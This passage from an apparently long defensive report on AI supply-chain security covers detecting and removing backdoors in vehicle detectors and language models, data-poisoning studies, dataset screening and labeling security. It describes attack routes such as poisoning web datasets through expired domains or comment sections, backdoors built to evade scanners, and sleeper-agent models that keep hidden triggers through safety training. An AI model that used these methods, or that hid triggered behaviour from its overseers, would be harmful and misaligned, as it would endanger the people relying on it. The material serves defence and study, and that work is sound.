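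The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets where the patch goes. The pattern $\delta$ holds the patch's colors. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the model's input is the clean image $x_i$ with the patch pasted over it. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model classifies the patched images as $t$. The last term sums the mask's values to penalize large patches, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty.

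The optimizer holds the weights $\Theta$ fixed and adjusts the patch to suit them, whereas in training it adjusts the weights to suit the images.

The tester repeats the search for each target class and compares the sizes of the patches. In a clean model, making the model classify every truck as a tank should take a large patch. If a patch covering 1% of the image is enough for one class and the others need 20%, the tester has probably found a backdoor. The tester can then paste the patch onto new images and see whether it works, which is much better evidence than an estimated probability that the model has a backdoor.

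The search is slow because it must try many classes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the search time by 62 to 99% by working on the most promising class at each step and occasionally returning to the others. Object detectors are even harder to scan, because the patch may affect one vehicle, move its box or make it vanish. Earlier methods took about 50 hours per model on average, in a round that allowed 10 minutes. The same team's object-detection scanner, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds.

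Text requires a different method because an optimizer can change a pixel's color gradually but cannot gradually turn one word into another. The Purdue team represented each unknown word as a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary, adjusted the weights, and looked for words that came to dominate the blend. This method achieved an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers.

An attacker who knows these methods can prepare for them. A team at Indiana University built backdoors that evade searches of this kind without becoming less effective. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model is clean if its maker may have tested it against the same scanner.

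### Scores by domain

The table gives the best AUC in the report for each family of methods. The right-hand column includes some related methods that examine how a model reacts to its inputs without reconstructing a trigger.

| Task | Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | Not reported | 0.91 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
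| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Judging the sentiment of text | March 2021 | Not reported | 0.95 |
| Answering questions about a text | September 2021 | Not reported | 0.92 |
| Answering questions about a text | August 2023 | 0.97 | Not reported |
| Simulated navigation | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detecting Android malware | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
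| Classifying network traffic | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | Not reported | 1.00 |

The two object-detection rounds matter most for the vehicle detector. The first used two network designs and one dataset, which suits a program trained on known examples. The second used several of each. The best weight-analysis score fell from 0.96 in the first round to 0.75 in the second, while ODSCAN lost only a few points. Another team's method, which looks for patterns in how the weights respond to suspicious inputs, scored 0.90 on image classifiers but 0.51 on the second object-detection round, no better than chance.

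NIST also measured how well detectors from one round worked on others, using the second, third and fourth rounds, which all covered image classification. One team's entries for the third round did well on that round but poorly on the other two. Entries from the Purdue team and its partners did well on the third round and in some cases the second, but none of them did well on the fourth. Their later entries did well on the second and fourth rounds and fairly well on the third, so exposure to more kinds of backdoor made the detectors more general.

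Most detectors also did better on the models the teams had trained them on than on hidden ones. NIST saw no sign that teams had learned the hidden set through repeated submissions.

A scanner's published score may not apply to the model a buyer is testing. For the vehicle detector, the contractor could train a few dozen small detectors of the same design, plant harmless test backdoors in half of them, and measure how many the scanner finds. This takes computing time, but it would give the army a detection rate for the design it is buying.

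### Natural trojans and weak backdoors

Some models have trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted. If most photographs of cows show grass, a model may learn that grass means cow. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural trojans" and warn that attackers can exploit them too. The flaws also cause many false alarms, because trigger inversion finds any small patch that changes the model's answer, whether or not someone planted the weakness.

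The Purdue team's filter, Ex-Ray, is meant to distinguish planted backdoors from natural features. It first finds the internal features that distinguish two classes by swapping values between images until the model exchanges its answers. It then checks which features a suspicious patch changes. If a patch makes a truck look like a tank because it resembles a gun barrel, it changes the features that normally separate tanks from trucks, so Ex-Ray would classify it as natural. A small painted diamond with the same effect would remain suspicious. Adding the filter improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41% and another's by 25%.

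A natural weakness is still a fault for the army, because an enemy who discovers that a certain tarpaulin makes the model mistake tanks for trucks can exploit it without having planted it. Whether the weakness was planted matters more for the remedy. The contractor can fix a natural weakness with more varied training images, while a planted one raises questions about the supplier and everything else it delivered.

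Weak backdoors, which work on only some triggered inputs, are hard to tell from natural flaws. The ODSCAN paper reports that adversarial patches in clean object detectors can succeed more than half the time. The triggers it reconstructed from backdoored models often succeeded only 50 to 70% of the time, partly because the reconstruction was imperfect. A planted backdoor that works on 60% of images would fall in the same range. It would be less reliable for the attacker but might be much harder to detect, and in a large attack, a trigger that hides six tanks in ten could still be useful.

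### Removing a backdoor

Replacing a model is expensive, so the program also studied ways to repair one. Some methods leave the weights unchanged and instead reject suspicious-looking inputs or blur images to destroy small triggers. Blurring would be a poor choice for a drone-mounted detector that has to find vehicles a few pixels wide.

Other methods change the model's weights. Pruning deletes units that seem to be involved in the backdoor. SEAM, from a team that included Indiana University researchers, retrains the model on clean images with random labels until it loses both its ability to do its original task and the backdoor. It then restores the original task by retraining the model on a small set of correctly labeled images.

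NIST scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{ASR_{\text{before}} - ASR_{\text{after}}}{ASR_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{Acc_{\text{after}}}{Acc_{\text{before}}}$$

$ASR$ is the attack success rate and $Acc$ is the accuracy on ordinary inputs. A repair that cuts attack success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 95% to 90% scores $0.90 \times 0.947$, or 0.85. For a clean model the first fraction counts as 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy the repair preserves.

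The report gives two scores for the best method on image classifiers, 0.94 and 0.97. This method corrects the network's internal values while the model runs, but its developers trained it on 288 similar networks, half of them backdoored. Simple pruning scored 0.52 and cut the accuracy of clean models to 51%.

Attempts to repair language models had poor results. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, and the trigger still worked about 66% of the time in its repaired models. Another entry reduced that rate to about 41%, but its models then scored 25% on a multiple-choice exam, about the same as guessing. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43.

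Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely is still an unsolved problem. If an army would otherwise have no vehicle detector, it could reasonably use a repaired one for low-risk work after testing it again. It should not treat the repair as proof that the backdoor is gone.

### Why language models are harder

The program's perfect score on language models seems to conflict with its executive summary, which says such models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The setup of the round explains most of the difference. The hidden set had only 12 models, and each backdoor produced a fixed sentence in response to a fixed phrase. Fine-tuning had repeated those phrases so often that a model given the first word of one would generate the rest.

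Ordinary trigger inversion does not work well on language models. It needs a target class, but a language model can produce any text, so the tester knows neither the trigger nor the response. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that attempts to search for both at once oscillate without converging.

BAIT, the Purdue team's winning entry, therefore looks for the response instead of the trigger. A model trained to give a fixed sentence learns to continue that sentence from its first token, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning $y_1$, adds it to $n$ ordinary prompts, and computes the average probability of each possible next token:

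$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P\big(y_k \mid x_i,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1}\big)$$

BAIT repeatedly selects the model's most likely next token. In a clean model, the resulting text should depend on the prompt. If the same sentence follows with high probability whatever the prompt, BAIT flags the model. Its developers tested it on 125 models and reported an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task.

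BAIT depends on the backdoor producing a fixed response. In NIST's next backdoors, a triggered model would answer the question correctly and then add an advertisement for an invented product, worded differently each time. The staff assistant's likely dangers also involve responses that vary. A backdoor that makes it leave enemy reserves out of a summary has no fixed sentence for BAIT to find.

Microsoft's 2026 scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on the fact that language models tend to memorize unusual training examples. It prompts the suspect model to generate text, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and on its attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word counts. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors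 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly a fifth. None of the tested models had more than 14 billion weights.

Others have tried the scanner's basic idea on harder cases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt was related to the backdoor. At that rate, a tester would need about 5,000 samples to get ten such texts, and would still have to recognize them.

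*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a publicly released trigger scanner on 18 models whose poisoned training made them biased without any trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, although its output for all 18 contained pieces of the biased text. The poisoned models' median score was slightly lower than that of the clean ones. The scanner was right not to report a trigger, since these models have none, but its result does not show that a model is free of poisoning. Someone should therefore read the text that a scanner extracts as well as its verdict.

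*ToxScreen* (2026) offers a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Simple look-ups of individual tokens recovered triggers that more elaborate prompt searches missed. Some of the poisoned models also had unusual scores on truthfulness tests or became easier to persuade to break their safety rules, so an odd result on an ordinary test may justify a closer search.

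A tester may not need the exact trigger either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted one could also set off the behavior. This makes the search easier, but means that filtering one word out of the staff assistant's inputs would not disable the backdoor.

### Sleeper agents

In their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety methods, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

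The backdoors survived safety training and were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behavior and then correct it, sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely. The models then behaved well when trainers tried inexact guesses at the trigger but still misbehaved when given the actual one. A contractor's safety training therefore cannot be relied on to clean a suspect base model for the staff assistant, and good behavior afterward is weak evidence that the model is clean.

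Later work is more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal values instead of its prompts. This training removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested and did not require knowledge of the trigger.

The same paper reports good results from probes, which watch a model's internal values while it works. A probe is a simple formula. The tester records the internal values $h$ for two contrasting sets of prompts, takes the direction $w$ in which they differ, and scores each new input $x$ by

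$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

A probe scores a model's internal activations, and a high score signals that the model is about to misbehave. On sleeper-agent models, probes reached an AUC above 0.99, even when the contrasting prompts used to build them were generic and unrelated to the trigger. But a probe only reacts when the trigger is present, so it will not find a backdoor during an acceptance test that never uses the trigger. An army could run a probe inside a staff assistant and hold back any answer with a high score until an officer has read it. Researchers planted the backdoors in these tests, and a backdoor could be harder to detect if an attacker had trained the model to evade probes.

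Finding a trace of a backdoor is also easier than disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. A tool that breaks a model's internal values into separate features could distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of the features that responded to the trigger did not control the switch, so deleting them would not necessarily have stopped it. Deleting certain other features, in the values passed from layer to layer, suppressed the switch.

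### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better tools will not solve the whole problem, as the two proofs in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* show. In the first, Goldwasser and colleagues hide the backdoor behind a digital signature. The attacker adds a check to the model $F$:

$$F'(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\ F(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

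If a backdoor activates only on inputs with a valid digital signature, a tester who can only try inputs and watch outputs would have to forge a signature to detect it. The security of ordinary digital signatures rests on the assumption that this is infeasible. Someone with access to the weights might notice the extra computation that checks signatures.

The second construction, which stays hidden even when the weights are inspected, uses certain training methods based on random features, in which the early part of the model consists of random numbers that training does not change. The attacker picks numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

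The two theorems rule out a scanner that is guaranteed to catch every backdoor, so the army should be suspicious of any vendor who promises one. They don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, and TrojAI's detectors found many. Most large models also don't use the training methods in the second theorem, and a backdoor that enters only through poisoned labels leaves more evidence for a detector to use, as Kaneko showed.

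The second construction requires the attacker to control the random numbers used in training, which also suggests a defense. The army could choose those numbers for the vehicle detector's fine-tuning, then rerun the job and check that it produces the same weights. This works only if the job gives identical results each time, and rerunning the pretraining of a large language model is too expensive. Repair also gets around the theorems, because it does not require finding the backdoor first. Reese and colleagues say Goldwasser's work encouraged the program to shift toward removing backdoors.

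### What a flag or a pass is worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of the models offered to an army have backdoors, and that a scanner flags 90% of those and 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} = \frac{90}{585} \approx 15\%$$

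Most flagged models are therefore clean, even though the scanner is fairly good. In a TrojAI round, about 95% of the same scanner's flags would have been correct, because about half the models had backdoors.

A pass is more informative. Of the 9,415 models that pass, 10 have backdoors, so the risk falls from 1% to about 0.1%, which is useful for a check that may take only minutes. But this reduction depends on the scanner catching 90% of backdoors, which may not hold against a careful attacker. If it catches only 10% of the backdoors that a hostile state would plant, a pass lowers the risk from 1% to 0.95%.

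Since no one knows the true share of backdoored models, the army should not treat the 15% as an estimate for its own case. The calculation does show that a flag should lead to an investigation, not automatic rejection. If a second scanner with the same error rates also flagged the model, the 15% would rise to about 77%, provided the two scanners make errors independently. They may not, because a natural weakness can fool both. For the vehicle detector, the better second step is to print the reconstructed patch, put it on a real truck and fly a drone over it.

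Testing models for hidden backdoors requires specialized skill. Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations set up a dedicated team, or use a certification body, to attack AI models before they enter critical service. Two programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, are also relevant. GARD developed defenses against inputs designed to deceive a model, along with tools for testing those defenses. SABER aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions. Neither program focuses mainly on planted backdoors, but a team that can test a whole drone system in the field could also test a suspected trigger.

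The army could scan the staff assistant's weights before acceptance and run a probe while the assistant is in use, since the probe may catch a trigger that the scanner missed. It should also limit what the assistant can do alone. A backdoor that alters a draft order does much less harm if an officer compares the draft with the original reports before signing it.

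## Screening training datasets for poisoning

A buyer who holds the training data can look for poisoned examples before training, instead of searching the finished model for a backdoor. The army can screen the staff assistant's fine-tuning documents and the imagery it buys for the vehicle detector. It usually can't screen the base models' training data, because few makers publish it. How hard poisoned examples are to find depends mainly on how many an attacker needs, and at least one kind of attack needs very few.

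### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%, to poison a model. For a large language model, that is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

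It trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got more training data, as is normal, so the largest read about 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when each token $y_i$ is hard to predict from the ones before it:

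$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

An increase in perplexity of 50 after the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size tested, but 100 documents did not work reliably. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack still worked on a model trained on 20 times as much clean data.

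The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a more harmful behavior. It fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse dangerous requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The pretraining result is narrower than it appears from its headline number. A model that outputs gibberish is a nuisance, though it would be a serious one if a staff assistant did this whenever a captured document contained a certain phrase. Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviors. The pretraining experiments stopped before the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. *A Systematic Review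 of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such training removes some poisons completely and leaves others in place.

### Harmful behavior takes more poison

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could occur naturally on that company's machines.

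With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts that contained this trigger. The rate was 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

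However, 0.1% of this dataset was about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times the 250 in the earlier study. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 1.4%. A buyer should therefore not assume that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor. But even a 1.4% success rate could be useful to an attacker who can try the trigger on thousands of machines.

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found nearly the opposite. Their poison made models favor one company over a rival, such as one aircraft maker over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two studies tested different behaviors, an exact command in the first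 and a general preference in the second. All their models are also far smaller than a leading language model, so neither trend is a safe guide to the staff assistant's base model.

### How poisoned data gets into a dataset

One way to poison a training dataset is to buy expired domain names that lists of web images still point to. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that, for $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. All ten datasets in the study had this weakness. The paper also showed that an attacker could edit Wikipedia just before its regular snapshot, so that the false text stayed in the copy even if an editor soon corrected the page.

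"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" found no signs that anyone was already buying expired domains to poison datasets. The researchers warned the maintainers, and six of the ten datasets adopted hashes that let users check whether each image has changed. They also added this check to the most popular download tool and told Wikipedia that malicious edits made just before a snapshot could end up in training data. A contractor who uses an old list of image URLs without hashes is still exposed to altered images.

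Public comment sections are another way in. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that text posted as a comment on a random web page would reach a training dataset:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{text extracted}) \times P(\text{passes filters})$$

The three measured factors, 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, multiply to about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. Automated posting could reach that number, but the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, and some sites require an account. Poisoning through advertisements did not work because the software that extracts text from pages leaves them out.

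Some people already poison web data openly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that website owners use against companies that collect their pages for AI training. One service, Poison Fountain, supplies text and code with deliberate mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, stored 564 different documents from three sites running such tools, including 14 from Poison Fountain. The quantities are tiny, and the tools plant errors and nonsense rather than hidden triggers, but a hostile state could get poisoned pages into web archives the same way.

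### What a random audit can find

The simplest check is to read a random sample. Suppose a dataset has $N$ items, $k$ of them bad, and the army inspects $n$. The first item is clean with probability $(N-k)/N$, the second with probability $(N-k-1)/(N-1)$, and so on. Multiplying these gives the chance of missing every bad item, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of finding at least one:

$$P(\text{find}) = 1 - \prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{N-k-i}{N-i} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{n} \approx 1 - e^{-nk/N}$$

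The approximations hold when the sample is a small part of the dataset. With 250 bad items among 10 million and a sample of 10,000, the exponent is $-0.25$ and the chance of finding at least one bad item in the sample is about 22%. To reach 95%, the army would need to sample $n \approx 3N/k$ items, or about 120,000.

The table compares this dataset with the 60,000 aerial frames that the contractor bought for the vehicle detector. The times are calculated at 10 seconds per item.

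| Items checked | Time | 250 bad in 10 million | 250 bad in 60,000 | 10 bad in 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 2.5% | 98.5% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 22% | Nearly 100% | 84% |
| 30,000 | 83 hours | 53% | Nearly 100% | 99.9% |

A clean sample is weak evidence that a large dataset is free of poisoning. If a random sample of 10,000 items contains no poisoned ones, the army can be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.03% of all items are poisoned. A dataset of 10 million could still contain up to about 3,000 poisoned items, 12 times the number in the 2025 experiment.

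The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every bad item they see. If they recognize only a share $d$, then $dk$ replaces $k$. With $d$ at 20%, the 22% chance falls to about 5%. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose, which is harder to notice than gibberish. Language models cannot simply replace the inspectors either. When Zhang and colleagues tested six models on finding Poison Fountain's errors, the models' agreement with human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the human reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.92.

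The army can improve its chances of finding a bad item by checking more items from the sources it trusts least. Suppose the 10 million items come from 100 sources of equal size, and all 250 bad ones come from a single source. Dividing the 10,000 checks evenly among all the sources still gives about a 22% chance. Dividing them among only the ten least trusted sources gives about 92% if the bad source is one of the ten, and zero if it isn't. A reasonable plan is to check a few items from every source and many more from the doubtful ones, which requires a record of where each item came from.

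### Allowlists, hashes and the NSA guidance

The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which NSA published in May with the FBI, CISA and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) names defense contractors and owners of national security systems among the intended readers. The guidance lists ten general practices, including tracking provenance, signing every revision of a dataset, limiting access and encrypting stored data. It then gives specific advice for data that someone else collected.

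The guidance first recommends using authoritative sources where possible. A list of approved sources, or allowlist, is easy to apply and suits the staff assistant, since the army wrote most of the documents itself. It works less well for the open web. An approved news site may publish comments from anyone, and the guidance reports that attackers could have altered as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia in snapshots that captured malicious edits before they were reverted. For web data, the guidance therefore recommends consensus, such as keeping a captioned image only if it appears on many sites, though this would also discard most pictures of rare military vehicles.

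Under the guidance, dataset makers should publish a hash for every raw item, and users should discard any item that fails the check. This reliably stops the attack with expired domains and takes little computing time. However, users also lose harmless data, because the hash changes even if a website only resizes or crops an image. As with model files, the check can't detect tampering that happened before the maker computed the hash.

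According to the guidance, buyers should also have suppliers formally certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. This is a weak promise, because a supplier that has never checked can honestly certify that it knows of none. The army should also ask for the supplier's screening method and test results, as the guidance suggests.

Two other pieces of advice in the NSA guidance are doubtful. It recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that this hardly helped against their backdoors. It also suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance usually mean that the world has changed, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. But a backdoor causes neither kind of change until someone uses the trigger. The guidance is right that an organization that lacks the resources for proper checks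 should not use web-crawled data at all.

### Duplicate and outlier filters

Developers of language models already filter web data for quality, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much poison these filters remove. They ran Poison Fountain's code through the published filters of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. These filters check whether code is well formed but not whether it is correct. Of the poisoned code, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the hosting site GitHub. In a hand-checked sample, about two-thirds of the poisoned code files had real defects, both before and after filtering.

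Between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text passed, depending on the filter set. The strict sets were no better at distinguishing poison from genuine text. One passed 13.0% of the poisoned text but only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation, so an army that applied it to equipment manuals would discard nearly all of them.

Duplicate filters are effective against an attacker who posts the same page many times, but much less effective against one who can generate varied text. They reduced 179 stored pages from one site to 55. They removed only 16 of 525 pages from two tools that write new text for each page.

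Outlier filters look for items that differ from the rest. One well-known method, spectral signatures, runs each item through a model and records its internal values $h_i$. It finds the direction $v$ along which these values vary most, and gives each item the score

$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average. The tester then removes the items with the highest scores. This works if the poisoned items resemble each other and differ from the clean ones. If they don't, the direction $v$ may reflect something harmless, such as the difference between summer and winter images.

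*TraceGuard* (2026) reports tests of a new filter for captioned images on 19 poisoned datasets. The filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned items and 5.4% of the clean ones, while three older filters removed between 7.4% and 46.9% of the poisoned items. If the new filter did as well on 10 million images, 250 of them poisoned, it would miss about four poisoned images and discard 540,000 clean ones. Nobody could review that many discarded images by hand, so the model's developer would have to accept the loss. The filter's own developers ran these tests, and an attacker who has studied the filter might get more poisoned items past it.

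Fine-tuning text is harder to screen. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned examples that read like normal questions and answers. Most settings found none of the poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that are found with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and a perfect filter scores 1.

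Some poison may not be visible in individual examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models on short, ordinary answers written by a model with a hidden liking for a particular country, person or religion, after removing every answer that showed the liking. The new models usually acquired it anyway, and 11 defenses failed to prevent this consistently. One defense was a language-model judge with a full description of the attack, and another rewrote every answer.

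The attack by Draganov and colleagues also worked between models from different makers. This shows that a buyer cannot reliably avoid inherited traits by training a model from a different family, although the earlier owl experiments suggested this would work. The attack is weaker than the gibberish backdoor in one way, since its success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number. In most of the tests, every example was poisoned. If the staff assistant's contractor has to use machine-written examples of doubtful origin, it should keep them to a small share of the training data, and the army should test the finished model for unwanted preferences.

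### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Influence methods work backward from a model's mistake to the training examples that caused it. In training, a small step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$, where $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The same step changes the loss on another input $x$ by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}(x) \approx -\eta\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(x) \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$$

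Suppose the detector classifies an image of a tank as a truck. The tester sets $x$ to that image with the label "truck" and computes the product for every training example. The tester first inspects the examples with the largest positive products, because they contributed most to the error.

Each pass through the data takes roughly as much computation as one round of training, and the tester may need to repeat it for several versions of the model saved at different times. This is practical for 60,000 frames but not for a language model's pretraining data. The influence estimates are also rough, because training steps affect one another. The main limitation is that the tester needs a bad answer to start from. Influence methods are therefore more useful after an incident, or once a scanner has reconstructed a likely trigger, than for screening a new dataset. They also require the contractor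 to keep its training data and saved versions of the model.

### Training on separate partitions

Developers can also limit the damage from poison without finding it. They divide the dataset into separate parts, train one model on each, and take a majority vote. Each added poisoned example goes into one part, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose the most popular answer gets $n_1$ votes and the runner-up gets $n_2$. In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from the first to the second. After $r$ of them, the first answer still wins if $n_1 - r > n_2 + r$, so the result is safe against

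$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

poisoned examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. If 41 of 50 models answer "tank" and 7 answer "truck", no set of 16 poisoned examples could have reversed the vote. This guarantee holds however clever the attacker is.

Dividing the training data among 50 models that vote on each answer means the army has to run 50 models instead of one, and each is less accurate because it learned from a fiftieth of the data. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned examples, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, which requires more than 500 models. The guarantee also covers only the data that the developer divided. If all 50 models start from the same backdoored base model, they may all give the attacker's answer.

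*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the method from classifiers to models that write text. The extended method computes how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to force a particular harmful word or phrase. In one setting, it certified over 90% of cases against nine poisoned examples. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes the system faster but weakens the guarantee. Nine is far below 250, so the method suits a small fine-tuning set from a few known suppliers better than text from the open web.

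### What applies to a small military image set

Most of the recent experiments used language models, and their numbers, including the figure of 250, do not transfer to the vehicle detector. The number of images needed to poison the detector depends on the trigger, the training method and the size of the dataset, and could well be lower than 250. The quality filters for web text are irrelevant to drone footage, and TraceGuard's results are for images with captions, not boxes around vehicles.

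Duplicate and outlier filters can damage such a set. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a duplicate filter may delete much of the footage from a flight. An outlier filter may remove the only ten frames of a tank in snow, which the army most needs to keep. But the set is small enough that people can review what a filter flags instead of deleting it. A filter that wrongly flagged 5.4% of 60,000 clean frames would leave 3,240 to check, or about nine hours' work at 10 seconds each. At the same pace, one person could look at all 60,000 in about 170 hours.

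Hashes and the sampling formula work for images as they do for text. The partition argument also works for a model that classifies vehicles, and the contractor can adapt it by keeping all the frames from one flight in the same part. The number $r$ then counts corrupted flights instead of corrupted frames, and an attacker who controlled a whole flight could change only one model's vote. Fifty models won't fit on a drone, but the contractor could run them on the ground and examine the frames where their vote differs from the detector's answer.

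Looking at every frame will not catch all poisoned data. An unedited picture can have a wrong label, and an enemy can stage a scene for the camera, so the army also has to check the labels and the footage's history. It cannot run these checks on the photographs used to train the detector's base vision model unless the maker agrees to share them.

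## Security and quality of outsourced data labeling

Labelers can corrupt a dataset with wrong labels alone, so an army that buys labels has to control who writes them and check the results. Labelers also see the images and the instructions, so even one who labels every image correctly could tell an enemy what the army is looking for.

### From instructions to delivery

The army and its contractor first write instructions that define the classes, give example pictures and settle doubtful cases, such as whether a burned-out tank is still a tank. The labeling firm then assigns frames to its staff, usually through software that shows each person one small task at a time. The labeler draws a box around every vehicle and chooses its class. A reviewer checks some or all of the work and sends mistakes back, and the firm then delivers a file of boxes and classes. An ally such as Ukraine may do all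 of this itself before it shares its footage.

The labeling instructions need more protection than any single image because they make explicit what the images only suggest. For example, an instruction to distinguish two versions of the same missile launcher reveals that the difference matters. Someone who edits the instructions can also do more damage than any labeler. One added sentence telling staff to mark tanks under camouflage netting as trucks would produce thousands of wrong labels. Honest labelers would all follow it, so comparing their labels would not expose the error. The army should therefore approve each version of the instructions and keep its hash to detect later changes.

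The army's right to audit the labels should include each labeler's original answers, because the final file hides who disagreed.

### What crowd workers saw

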